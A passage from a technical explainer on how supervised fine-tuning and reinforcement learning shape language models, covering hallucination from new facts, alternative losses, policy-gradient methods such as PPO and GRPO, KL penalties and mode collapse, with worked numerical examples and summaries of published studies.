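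The pushes on the logits show how this could happen. Suppose that, for unfamiliar people, a model answers "I am not sure" with probability 0.4 and spreads the other 0.6 evenly over 365 dates. SFT then trains it on the correct birthdays of many such people. Each date is correct for about one in 365 of them, so the average push on a date is (1 − 0.6) / 365, or about +0.001. The average push on "I am not sure" is −0.4. The network has to memorise each birthday separately, but every example pushes it towards naming some date. For a person whose birthday the model already knows, it might give "I am not sure" a probability of only 0.02, and the push on that answer would be −0.02.

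*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman et al., 2024) tested the conjecture by varying the share of fine-tuning examples that contained new facts. The questions were closed-book, so the model had to answer from memory. It learned the new facts much more slowly than facts that agreed with what it knew. As it learned them, its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly, and it became worse at using knowledge it already had. Because the model learns new facts slowly, much of the damage should come late in training, which is a reason to limit the number of passes through the data.

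*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises two later studies that suggest different mechanisms. Kang and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuned models answer unfamiliar questions the way their training examples answered such questions. This is close to Schulman's argument, and it implies that demonstrations of "I am not sure" for unknown facts would teach the model to admit ignorance. Sun and colleagues (2025) found that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. A model that had just learned that someone was born in Perth might name Perth in answer to other questions. It is less clear that demonstrations of uncertainty would prevent this.

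The same 2025 paper argues that results from earlier experiments may not carry over to other tasks, because those experiments mixed several types of knowledge in training and relied mainly on closed-book questions. According to *Gradual Learning* (2024), earlier research found that fine-tuning on facts the model can probably already answer raises test accuracy and reduces overfitting, compared with fine-tuning on all the data. The evidence supports the claim that fine-tuning on unknown facts makes a model invent facts more often, but it does not establish that a habit of answering without grounds is the only or main cause. Either way, annotators face a practical difficulty because they cannot see what a model knows when they write a demonstration.

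### Losses other than log-likelihood

Li and colleagues compare the log loss with a family of losses that push less on improbable tokens, such as those of an unknown fact. If π is the probability that the model gives to the demonstrated token, the loss is

(1 − π^α) / α

As α approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary −log π. At α = 1 it is 1 − π. The push on the demonstrated token's logit is π^α × (1 − π), so it depends on α as follows:

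| Probability of the demonstrated token | Log loss | α = 1 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | Almost 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.002 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

With α = 1, the earlier pushes from the demonstration of "Canberra" are multiplied by 0.6, giving +0.24, −0.18 and −0.06. A demonstration that the model gave a probability of 0.01 would have almost no effect on the model.

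These losses also have a different optimum from the log loss. Suppose the three answers appear in the demonstrations with frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A model trained on the log loss would match these frequencies. At α = 0.5, the optimal probabilities are proportional to the squares of the frequencies, which gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At α = 1, the optimum gives "Canberra" a probability of 1. The alternative losses therefore sharpen the model's distribution, which makes the model less calibrated but more likely to produce the most common answer.

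Li and colleagues fine-tuned models from the Llama, DeepSeekMath and Qwen2.5 families, with up to 32 billion parameters, and compared the log loss mainly with α = 1. They arranged the tasks by how well the base model already predicted the demonstrations. Mathematics was at the strong end and medical questions were in the middle. At the weak end were puzzles that draw words in large letters made of ordinary characters, which they considered absent from the pre-training data. The results for one model on each task, as average accuracy in per cent, were:

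| Task and model | Mean probability before SFT | Base model | Log loss | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medicine, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Letter puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 |

All four models tested on mathematics did better with α = 1 than with the log loss. They gained about as much when Li and colleagues kept the log loss but skipped every token with a probability below 0.2, so the log loss had done worse because of the improbable tokens. On the puzzles, improbable tokens contained what the models needed to learn. The log loss also did better than α = 1 in all seven low-resource languages that Li and colleagues tested, including Yoruba and Zulu.

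Model size had a similar effect when the data stayed the same. After general instruction tuning, the α = 1 model's win rate against the log-loss model, judged automatically and corrected for length, was 41 per cent at 3 billion parameters, 50 per cent at 7 billion and 58 per cent at 14 billion.

Li and colleagues sampled mathematical responses at temperature 1, which may explain part of the gain in mathematics, because a sharper distribution helps at that temperature even if the model has learned nothing more. They used temperature 0 for medicine and the puzzles. A log-loss model sampled at a lower temperature might close some of the gap. α = 1 also scored higher on code, but by a smaller margin (77.8 against 74.7 per cent).

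Which loss works better depends on the reliability of the demonstrations as well as the strength of the model. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions of which it already answered 82 per cent correctly. With clean labels, accuracy rose to 95.0 per cent under the log loss and 93.4 per cent under α = 1. When they corrupted a small share of the labels, accuracy was only 27.0 per cent under the log loss but 91.6 per cent under α = 1. Even with a strong base model, therefore, the log loss remains the safer choice when the labels are clean.

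Yu and colleagues object to methods that weight tokens by probability because a low probability alone does not show whether a token is a mistake in the demonstration or a hard step that the model needs to learn. Some newer methods also use the entropy of the model's prediction, which separates tokens where the model spread its probability over many options from those where it concentrated it on a different token.

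Sharpening also limits any later RL, because RL can only reinforce responses that the model still produces. Yu and colleagues describe several recent methods that, for this reason, preserve the probability of alternative tokens during SFT.

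## The policy gradient and how it differs from imitation

In reinforcement learning, a reward model or a verifier gives each response y to a prompt x a number, the reward R(x, y). If we take that number as given, the objective is the average reward of the model's own responses:

J = Σ π(y | x) R(x, y)

The sum is over every possible response, and training averages J over the prompts. Many developers also subtract a KL penalty for departing from a reference model, which is a fixed earlier version of the model.

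### Deriving the gradient

Nobody can evaluate this sum for real responses, because there are far too many of them. The policy gradient is a way to estimate its slope from a few samples. The derivation, which Lambert gives in a more general form, has four steps:

1. Only the probabilities depend on the network's weights, so ∇J = Σ R(x, y) ∇π(y | x), where ∇ stands for the gradient.
2. The derivative of a logarithm gives ∇log π = ∇π / π, and therefore ∇π = π ∇log π.
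3. Substituting this into the first step gives ∇J = Σ π(y | x) R(x, y) ∇log π(y | x).
4. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so ∇log π(y | x) = Σₜ ∇log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

The second step uses the log-derivative identity to put the factor π back in front of each term, which turns the sum into an average over the model's own samples. Software can then estimate the gradient by drawing a response, scoring it and multiplying the gradient of its log-probability by the score. Ronald Williams published this method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

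Computing the policy gradient does not require differentiating the reward, so the reward can come from a program that runs unit tests or from a person's verdict. The same derivation covers a model that uses tools or browses the web. Responses from the tools and websites add factors to the probability of the whole episode, but these factors do not depend on the model's weights, so their gradient is zero.

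### Three differences from SFT

SFT also follows the gradient of the log-probability of whole responses. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, write both updates in the same form, which leaves three differences:

| | SFT | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the response | A person or another model | The model in training |
| Weight on its gradient | 1 | The reward, usually minus a baseline |
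| Can the weight be negative? | No | Yes |

To see their effect, suppose that "Canberra" earns a reward of 1, "Sydney" 0 and "I am not sure" 0.5. The model's average reward is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.65. Averaging the softmax gradient over the model's samples gives a push on each answer's logit of

πᵢ × (Rᵢ − 0.65)

| Answer | Probability | Reward | Policy-gradient push | Push from an SFT demonstration of "Canberra" |
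|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.6 | 1 | +0.21 | +0.40 |
| Sydney | 0.3 | 0 | −0.195 | −0.30 |
| I am not sure | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.015 | −0.10 |

A step of size 1 along the policy gradient changes the probabilities to 0.682, 0.227 and 0.091. SFT pushes "Sydney" down three times as hard as "I am not sure", whereas the policy gradient pushes it down 13 times as hard, because a falsehood receives a lower reward than an admission of ignorance.

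"I am not sure" loses probability because its reward of 0.5, though positive, is below the average of 0.65. For a weaker model that answers "Canberra" with probability 0.2, "Sydney" with 0.7 and "I am not sure" with 0.1, the average is 0.25, so the push on "I am not sure" is +0.025. The same reward can therefore raise the probability of an honest answer early in training and lower it later. The average reward is highest when "Canberra" has a probability of 1, whereas a model trained on cross-entropy would match the frequencies in its data.

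The push includes the factor πᵢ because the model writes its own responses. If "Canberra" had a probability of 0.01 and "Sydney" 0.89, a demonstration of "Canberra" would push it up by 0.99. The policy gradient would push it up by only 0.0094, because the model would hardly ever write it.

The same factor makes negative weights safe. In SFT they would leave the loss without a minimum, but in RL training can penalise a response only after the model has sampled it. As "Sydney" becomes less probable, the model samples it less often, so the average update lowering its probability shrinks towards zero.

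### Baselines and advantages

In practice, developers estimate the average push from a small number of responses, and individual responses can give very different updates. The next table shows the push on "Canberra" from each possible sample, first with the raw reward as the weight and then with the reward minus 0.65.

| Sampled answer | Chance of sampling it | Push on "Canberra", raw reward | Push on "Canberra", reward − 0.65 |
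|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.6 | +0.40 | +0.14 |
| Sydney | 0.3 | 0 | +0.39 |
| I am not sure | 0.1 | −0.30 | +0.09 |

Both columns average +0.21. With raw rewards, a sample of "Canberra" gives the same update as an SFT demonstration, "Sydney" gives no update, and "I am not sure" makes the correct answer less likely. After the subtraction, every sample makes "Canberra" more likely, and the variance of the push falls by more than three quarters.

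The number subtracted from the reward is called the baseline, and the difference is called the advantage. Subtracting a baseline b leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as b does not depend on the sampled response. The subtracted term averages to b Σ π ∇log π = b Σ ∇π, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1.

A simple way to meet that condition is to sample several responses to a prompt and set each response's baseline to the average reward of the others. Lambert describes this method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), as exactly unbiased, because a response's own reward is not included in its baseline.

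### What PPO and GRPO change

Sampling responses is slow, so developers often take more than one gradient step on each batch. After the first step, the responses come from a slightly older policy, π_old, and the average is no longer over the current model's samples. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) corrects for this with the ratio

ρₜ = π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / π_old(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

and maximises the average over tokens of

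min[ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₜ]

Here Aₜ is the token's advantage, and the clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint. On the first step every ratio is 1, so the gradient equals the ordinary policy gradient. Later, clipping removes a token's gradient once its probability has moved far enough in the desired direction.

If ε is 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.3 when the model wrote it, the token's gradient becomes zero once that probability rises above 0.36 with a positive advantage, or falls below 0.24 with a negative one. If updates on other tokens have moved the probability in the wrong direction, the gradient remains and can correct the error.

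Clipping restricts rare tokens more in absolute terms. If a token has a probability of 0.01, clipping stops encouraging increases once it reaches 0.012. Lambert notes that this can prevent a model from learning an important reasoning step that it seldom writes. Wen and colleagues allowed ratios from 0.8 to 1.28 in their RL experiments, which leaves more room for increases than for decreases.

PPO also trains a value network, usually another copy of the language model, to predict the final reward from each partial response. Its predictions serve as a separate baseline for every token. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced, keeps the clipping but drops this network. For each prompt it samples a group of G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, and every token of response i gets the advantage

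Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If one response in a group of eight is correct, its advantage is about +2.65 and each of the others gets about −0.38. If four are correct, the advantages are +1 and −1. Without division by the standard deviation, they would be +0.875 and −0.125 with one correct response, and +0.5 and −0.5 with four. The division therefore gives extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits it, which makes the advantages equal to those of RLOO apart from a constant factor. Lambert points out that omitting it also weakens learning from the hardest prompts, where a single success may be especially useful.

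GRPO in its usual form averages the loss over the tokens of each response, as some SFT software does. Each token in a wrong 1,000-token response therefore gets a tenth of the penalty of a token in a wrong 100-token response.

### Crediting single tokens

In GRPO and REINFORCE, one score determines the weight of every token. If a model gets nine steps of a calculation right and the tenth wrong, training lowers the probability of all ten. Identifying which tokens caused the result is called the credit assignment problem, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as still open for language models that reason at length.

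The method works because irrelevant effects cancel over many samples. Suppose a model begins half its responses with "First" and half with "So", and this choice doesn't affect whether the answer is right. A correct response makes its opening word more likely, and an incorrect one makes it less likely, so the average effect on each word is zero. The update from any single response still includes these irrelevant effects, and a longer response includes more of them.

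Responses have become much longer. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts them at about 500 tokens for school-level maths problems and over 30,000 for hard competition problems. Agents act over many turns and produce even longer records, which averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens in one software-engineering set-up. When such a run fails, a wrong tool call on the third turn gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

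Zhang defines the credit of an action as the difference in expected reward between that action and an alternative taken from the same state. When the model only writes text, a developer can estimate this by returning to a point in the response and sampling several continuations of each action. When the model is an agent that changes a website or database, the developer would also have to restore the website or database to its earlier state.

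Without such a replay, a record of an agent's actions may not even show whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with a simple case, which we can picture as an agent choosing between two buttons. The agent chooses using a signal that the record omits, and it always succeeds. The left button may always work while the right one works only when the signal favours it, or the reverse may be true. Both possibilities produce the same record, but pressing the left button instead of the right raises the chance of success in the first and lowers it in the second.

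Zhang counts 56 methods for assigning credit, published between January 2024 and July 2026. Some sample continuations from intermediate points, and others train a model to score each reasoning step. Two researchers read a subset of 42 papers in full, and 32 of those propose methods that respond to the lack of a reliable way to check intermediate steps. But errors in a learned step score become part of the training signal.

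### How much a response can teach

SFT has a target for every token, whereas a verifier may return a single 0 or 1 for a response of thousands. The blog post *bits per sample* compares the information in the two signals for an answer one token long. If the model's pass rate is p, seeing the correct answer provides −log₂ p bits. A 0-or-1 reward provides at most the entropy of the outcome, on average:

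−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Pass rate | Bits from the correct answer | Bits from a 0-or-1 reward | Chance of a success in eight samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 | 0.008% |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 | 7.7% |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 99.6% |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 | Almost 100% |

At a pass rate of 1 per cent, about 92 per cent of groups of eight contain no success. Every response in these groups has an advantage of zero, so they give GRPO no training signal. Wen and colleagues describe the same problem in terms of the gradient. With the pass rate p as the baseline, the successful responses have a combined weight of p(1 − p), which is 0.0099 when p is 1 per cent, while a demonstration always has a weight of 1.

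For a one-token answer, the reward carries more information than the answer itself when the pass rate is above 50 per cent. Real responses are much longer, so this comparison overstates how much information RL gets per token. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), a token provides about 3 bits for most of pre-training, while RL on long reasoning provides less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. That is a difference of at least 30,000 times, and it would be in the millions for agents that write a million tokens per task.

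These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn. The pre-training figure also includes the entropy of the text, which is of no use to the model. For example, a sentence beginning "Bob's favourite colour is" may contain no clue to how it ends, but training still pushes the model towards whichever colour the writer chose.

One reply to the information argument is that the few bits in a reward directly concern the task. *bits per sample* concedes this, and *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) uses it to explain how RL can work. The latter essay, which its author labels speculative, argues that most of what SFT learns from a demonstration is incidental wording, which obscures the part that matters for success. It cites the large gains that RL can produce in as few as ten steps. It also accepts that RL needs a reasonable pass rate at the start, because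 a model cannot learn a language from so few bits.

If RL transmits little information, a small change to the model should be enough to store it. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* tested this with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Its RL run used about 10,000 maths problems with 32 responses each, which produced about 320,000 rewards carrying at most one bit each. The smallest version of LoRA, with 3 million trained parameters, matched full fine-tuning in RL. This agrees with the estimate but doesn't test it closely, because 3 million parameters could store far more than 320,000 bits.

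Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the update much further. They used fixed random matrices to spread a few trained numbers across the whole network, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Its accuracy was as follows:

| Trained parameters | RL (GRPO) | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

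Thirteen parameters take up 26 bytes. The researchers estimate that SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well as RL. They attribute this to the same cancellation that makes credit assignment possible. Features of a response that affect the reward accumulate over repeated samples, while the others average out. A demonstration has no reward attached, so SFT has to store both its useful and incidental features.

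The experiment is good evidence that RL can work by changing a model very little, but weaker evidence about why. The SFT runs used solutions that the model had not written, so they differed from the RL runs in both the source of the responses and the weights. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that SFT on the model's own outputs might behave differently. Qwen models also needed fewer trained parameters than Llama models, perhaps because they had seen similar problems in pre-training.

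The size of RL's gain is uncertain too. Morris and colleagues give the accuracy before training as 76 per cent in the text but as 88.2 per cent in a table whose baselines come from another paper. If the higher figure is right, RL training of 13 parameters raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points instead of 15, and SFT with the same number of parameters lowered it.

Demonstrations can be far more effective than RL when the model starts from a low score. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, built a set of synthetic tasks in which a model diagnoses failures in AI training runs and a program scores each diagnosis from 0 to 1. In a pilot, the base model scored 0.311 on the hard tasks. It scored 0.785 after SFT on 1,200 demonstrations, but only 0.314 after fifteen steps of GRPO. Fifteen steps is a short run, so this does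 not show that RL cannot learn the tasks.

Sagtani and Garg then measured what a longer run of 60 GRPO steps added beyond SFT. They found no detectable gain on tasks like those in training, and a gain of 0.33 percentage points on tasks of a different kind. Most of the errors left after SFT were the same in every sample, so the rewards within a group would be nearly equal. GRPO would then have almost no advantage to learn from, even though the average score was high.

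## The KL penalty and the distribution that RL aims at

If reward is the whole objective, the best possible model gives all its probability to the responses that score highest. Developers who want to keep more of the earlier model's behaviour subtract a penalty for departing from it:

J = Σ π(y | x) R(x, y) − β KL(π || π_ref)

The reference model π_ref is often the model produced by SFT. The coefficient β sets how much additional reward is needed to offset a given departure from π_ref. The penalty is a reverse KL divergence, which training software can estimate from the responses it is already scoring. In the simplest version, the software subtracts β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] from each response's reward.

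### The optimum

For a single prompt, a short calculation gives the distribution that maximises J. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets it out as follows:

1. The probabilities must sum to 1, so at the maximum the derivative of J with respect to π(y) is the same for every response. This means that R(y) − β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] is a constant.
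2. Solving for the log-probability gives log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + R(y) / β + constant.
3. Taking exponentials and dividing by their total, Z, gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y) / β) / Z

The optimum is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Rearranging this formula for R(y) and substituting it into J gives

J = β log Z − β KL(π || π*)

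Z does not depend on the model being trained, so maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the reverse KL from the model π to π*. This KL is separate from the penalty, which compares the model with the reference. It is zero only when π equals π*. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the identity above to prove that π* is the only optimum.

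In the example of Australia's capital, the reference probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the rewards are 1, 0 and 0.5. With β = 0.5, the three weights are 0.6 × e² ≈ 4.43, 0.3, and 0.1 × e ≈ 0.27. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the third row of the table.

| β | Canberra | Sydney | I am not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.778 | 0.143 | 0.079 |
| 0.5 | 0.886 | 0.060 | 0.054 |
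| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.00002 | 0.001 |
| Approaching 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At β = 0.5, the reference model scores 0.65 on J, and a model that always answers "Canberra" scores 0.745 because the penalty subtracts about a quarter of a point. The optimum scores 0.805. There, all three answers have the same reward after the penalty, also 0.805, so every advantage is zero and the average update is zero.

A small positive β has a different effect from β = 0 when several responses are correct. Suppose the reference model answers "Canberra" with probability 0.5, "It's Canberra" with 0.1 and "Sydney" with 0.4, and a verifier gives both correct wordings a reward of 1. As β approaches 0, the target probabilities approach 0.833, 0.167 and 0. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) proves that this limit is the reference model with the wrong answers filtered out and the relative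 probabilities of the correct ones preserved. When β is exactly 0, the objective doesn't favour any particular split between the two correct wordings, because every split earns the maximum reward.

### A Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula for π* as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(R / β) is the likelihood, and the optimum is the posterior. A likelihood cannot exceed 1, so we subtract 1 from every reward in the example, which leaves the optimum unchanged. With β = 0.5, the likelihoods are then 1, 0.14 and 0.37. Multiplying them by the prior and normalising gives 0.886, 0.060 and 0.054 again. The smaller β is, the more strongly the reward counts as evidence.

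Sometimes this reading is literal. If the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1, the optimum is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. With a verifier and a β close to 0, the optimum is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the answer being correct. When the reward is a reward model's score, I would treat "evidence" as an analogy, because the developer chooses the score's scale and β.

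The Bayesian reading separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. RL approximates the posterior by adjusting the model's weights, while rejection sampling can draw samples from a posterior without training, by discarding unacceptable responses and drawing again. A bad result may therefore come from a badly chosen target or a poor approximation to a good one.

Korbak and colleagues note that their account does not explain why reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL from the reference in experiments by Bai and colleagues (2022), and that it gives little help in choosing settings such as β. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the KL reaches a threshold. Early stopping also keeps the model near the reference, but the proof that training converges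 to the posterior does not cover it.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI used the penalised objective to train InstructGPT from GPT-3, in sizes of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and took most of the prompts from customers of OpenAI's programming interface. The training had three steps:

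1. The contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 went through SFT on them.
2. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to give the preferred response of each pair a higher score.
3. PPO trained the SFT model on 31,000 prompts, with the reward model's score as the reward.

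In the first step, the loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after a single pass through the training data. Ouyang and colleagues still trained for 16 passes, because both the reward model's scores and human ratings kept improving, and they chose the final SFT model by its reward-model score. One likely reason that ratings improved while the loss rose is that cross-entropy penalises a model for giving low probability to the exact words a contractor chose, while a rater judges whether a single response is good. A model can therefore become overconfident about wording even as its typical response improves.

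The objective of the third step had three parts:

average of [R(x, y) − β log (π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x))] + γ × average of log π(text)

The first average is over the model's own responses to customer prompts, and the second is over pre-training text. The objective therefore combines a reverse KL towards the reward-weighted target with a forward KL from the pre-training corpus.

Ouyang and colleagues added the last term because RL without it made the models worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. With the term, the models recovered most of the loss and surpassed GPT-3 on one test, HellaSwag. Increasing β instead of adding the term reduced the reward substantially and never fully restored reading comprehension. Using GPT-3 rather than the SFT model as the reference gave similar results. Both changes may have fallen short because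 the penalty compared the trained model with the reference only on responses to customer prompts.

Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. SFT accounted for part of the improvement and RL added more, while the pre-training term made little difference to preferences. On tasks where the response should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

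The test prompts came from people using instruction-following models, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but results on prompts written for GPT-3 were similar. Contractors who had supplied no training data had much the same preferences as those who had. InstructGPT hedged too much on simple questions. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because they had told contractors to reward expressions of uncertainty, and the reward model learned to reward them too.

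SFT and RL took far less computation than pre-training. For the largest model, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and RL took 60, compared with 3,640 for pre-training GPT-3.

### What later developers kept

Many later developers still ran SFT followed by RL, but they took demonstrations from other models, used verifiers for mathematics and code, and often replaced PPO with GRPO. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) describes the standard objective as a reward and a KL penalty, with no pre-training term.

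Developers disagree about whether to use the KL penalty. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls it ubiquitous in RL for reasoning, although its direction and the method of estimating it vary. Kruszewski and colleagues cite several recipes that drop it by setting β to 0, including one from Mistral. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) lists other large-scale recipes that keep it, including the one for DeepSeek-R1.

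Zhang and Ba show that two runs with the same written objective may also apply different penalties. InstructGPT's penalty was part of the reward, so each token bore the cost of every later departure from the reference. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss and charges each token only for its own departure. Its usual estimate for a sampled token is

w − 1 − log w, where w = π_ref / π

The average of this estimate is the reverse KL, but the gradient GRPO computes from it is, on average, that of the forward KL. The software holds the sampled tokens fixed when it differentiates, so the gradient of the logarithm averages to zero and only the gradient of w remains. The resulting push on each logit is β(π_ref − π), which has the same form as the pre-training push, with the reference model in place of the corpus.

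Zhang and Ba also replace the fixed reference with a running average of the model's recent weights. This change and a new KL estimator together raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, from 50.8 to 53.9 per cent. Because the reference changes during training, the target does too, so the formula for π* with the original reference no longer describes where training ends.

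### Mode covering and mode seeking

Textbooks often say that minimizing forward KL makes a model cover all the modes (peaks) of a target distribution, while minimizing reverse KL makes it concentrate on one. A small example shows when this is true. Suppose the outcomes 0, 1 and 2 have target probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49, and the model can represent only distributions of the number of heads in two flips of a single coin, which may be biased.

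No coin matches this target. Minimising the forward KL gives a fair coin, with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. It covers both peaks but puts half its probability on an outcome the target almost never produces. Minimising the reverse KL gives a biased coin that puts about 95 per cent of its probability on one peak and almost nothing on the other.

If the model could assign the three probabilities freely, both divergences would be zero only at the target. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) shows the same contrast in simulations. A single bell curve fitted to a target with two peaks showed the textbook behaviour, but a flexible distribution reached the target under either divergence. A large language model is much closer to the flexible case, although its shared weights prevent it from setting every probability independently.

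Kruszewski and colleagues argue that reverse KL does reduce diversity in practice. They kept the target fixed, as the reference model with incorrect responses removed, and varied the training divergence from reverse KL to forward KL. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 theorems in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can check. Training close to reverse KL produced the highest success rate with one attempt, while training close to forward KL solved the most theorems within 256 attempts.

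All these runs had the same target, so the target cannot explain the difference. This is compatible with the result of GX-Chen and colleagues, which concerns a flexible model trained to the optimum. A real run uses limited samples and stops earlier, and the direction of the KL affects which parts of the target the model fits first. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *The Choice of Divergence* that developers have concentrated on reverse KL and neglected alternatives that might preserve diversity.

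Reversing the penalty, so that it becomes KL(π_ref || π), does not turn training into forward-KL minimisation. GX-Chen and colleagues show that it gives a different optimum,

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where Λ is the number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the example with β = 0.5, this gives 0.832, 0.110 and 0.058. The difference is larger when β is small. With β = 0.001, "Sydney" has a probability of about 0.0003 under the reversed penalty, whereas under the usual one its probability is too small for most software to store. But neither optimum favours a rare correct answer over a common one with the same reward.

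### Collapse in the target

Z cancels when we compare two responses under the usual optimum, which leaves

log [π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] + [R(y₁) − R(y₂)] / β

GX-Chen and colleagues use this formula to argue that much of the loss of diversity comes from the objective itself. If the reference model gives two responses the same probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, then with a β of 0.001, which they call common, the better response is e¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴³) times as likely as the other under the target distribution. So if a reward model scored one good essay slightly higher than another, the target distribution would almost never produce the second.

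If two responses have equal rewards, the target distribution keeps the ratio of their probabilities from the reference model, whatever the value of β. "Canberra" remains five times as likely as "It's Canberra". GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure of diversity because they require every high-reward response to have a high probability. The target does meet a weaker standard, under which RL only has to preserve the variety among correct responses. Their argument that the objective causes collapse is therefore stronger for graded rewards than for a verifier's 0 or 1.

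*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same optimum. It proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every response possible under the reference model keeps a probability above zero. The proof is correct, but a response with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never appear in practice. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove that when the gap between the best and second-best rewards is large enough relative to β, the optimum puts nearly all its probability on one strategy.

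GX-Chen and colleagues propose adding a bonus to the reward of every response above a quality threshold, chosen to cancel out the higher probability that the reference model gives to common responses. With β = 0.001, adding only 0.0016 to the reward of "It's Canberra" would make the two correct wordings equally likely in the target. Such a target is fragile, because an error of the same size in a reward model's score would shift the balance just as much. The conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), reports greater diversity with no loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

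### Collapse on the way to the target

Training can also lose diversity that the target would preserve. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse policy-gradient training without a penalty and derive how the ratio of two responses changes over time:

rate of change of log (π₁ / π₂) = π₁A₁ − π₂A₂

A is the advantage. Two correct responses have the same advantage, but training pushes the more probable one up more because the model samples it more often. In the example with two correct wordings, the first pushes are +0.20 for "Canberra", +0.04 for "It's Canberra" and −0.24 for "Sydney". If we follow the equation until "Sydney" has fallen to 1 per cent, "It's Canberra" has fallen from 10 per cent to about 3 per cent, even though it always earned full reward. The target for a small β gives it 17 per cent.

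A KL penalty pulls the two wordings back towards their original ratio, but only weakly when β is small. The analysis also assumes that every response has its own logit. In a real network, a step that makes "Canberra" more likely may also make "It's Canberra" more likely, which would slow or prevent the drift. *SAGE* (2026) describes a similar concentration on common responses when training does include a reverse-KL penalty. This can happen during training, but the optimum of the penalised objective keeps equally rewarded responses in their original ratio.

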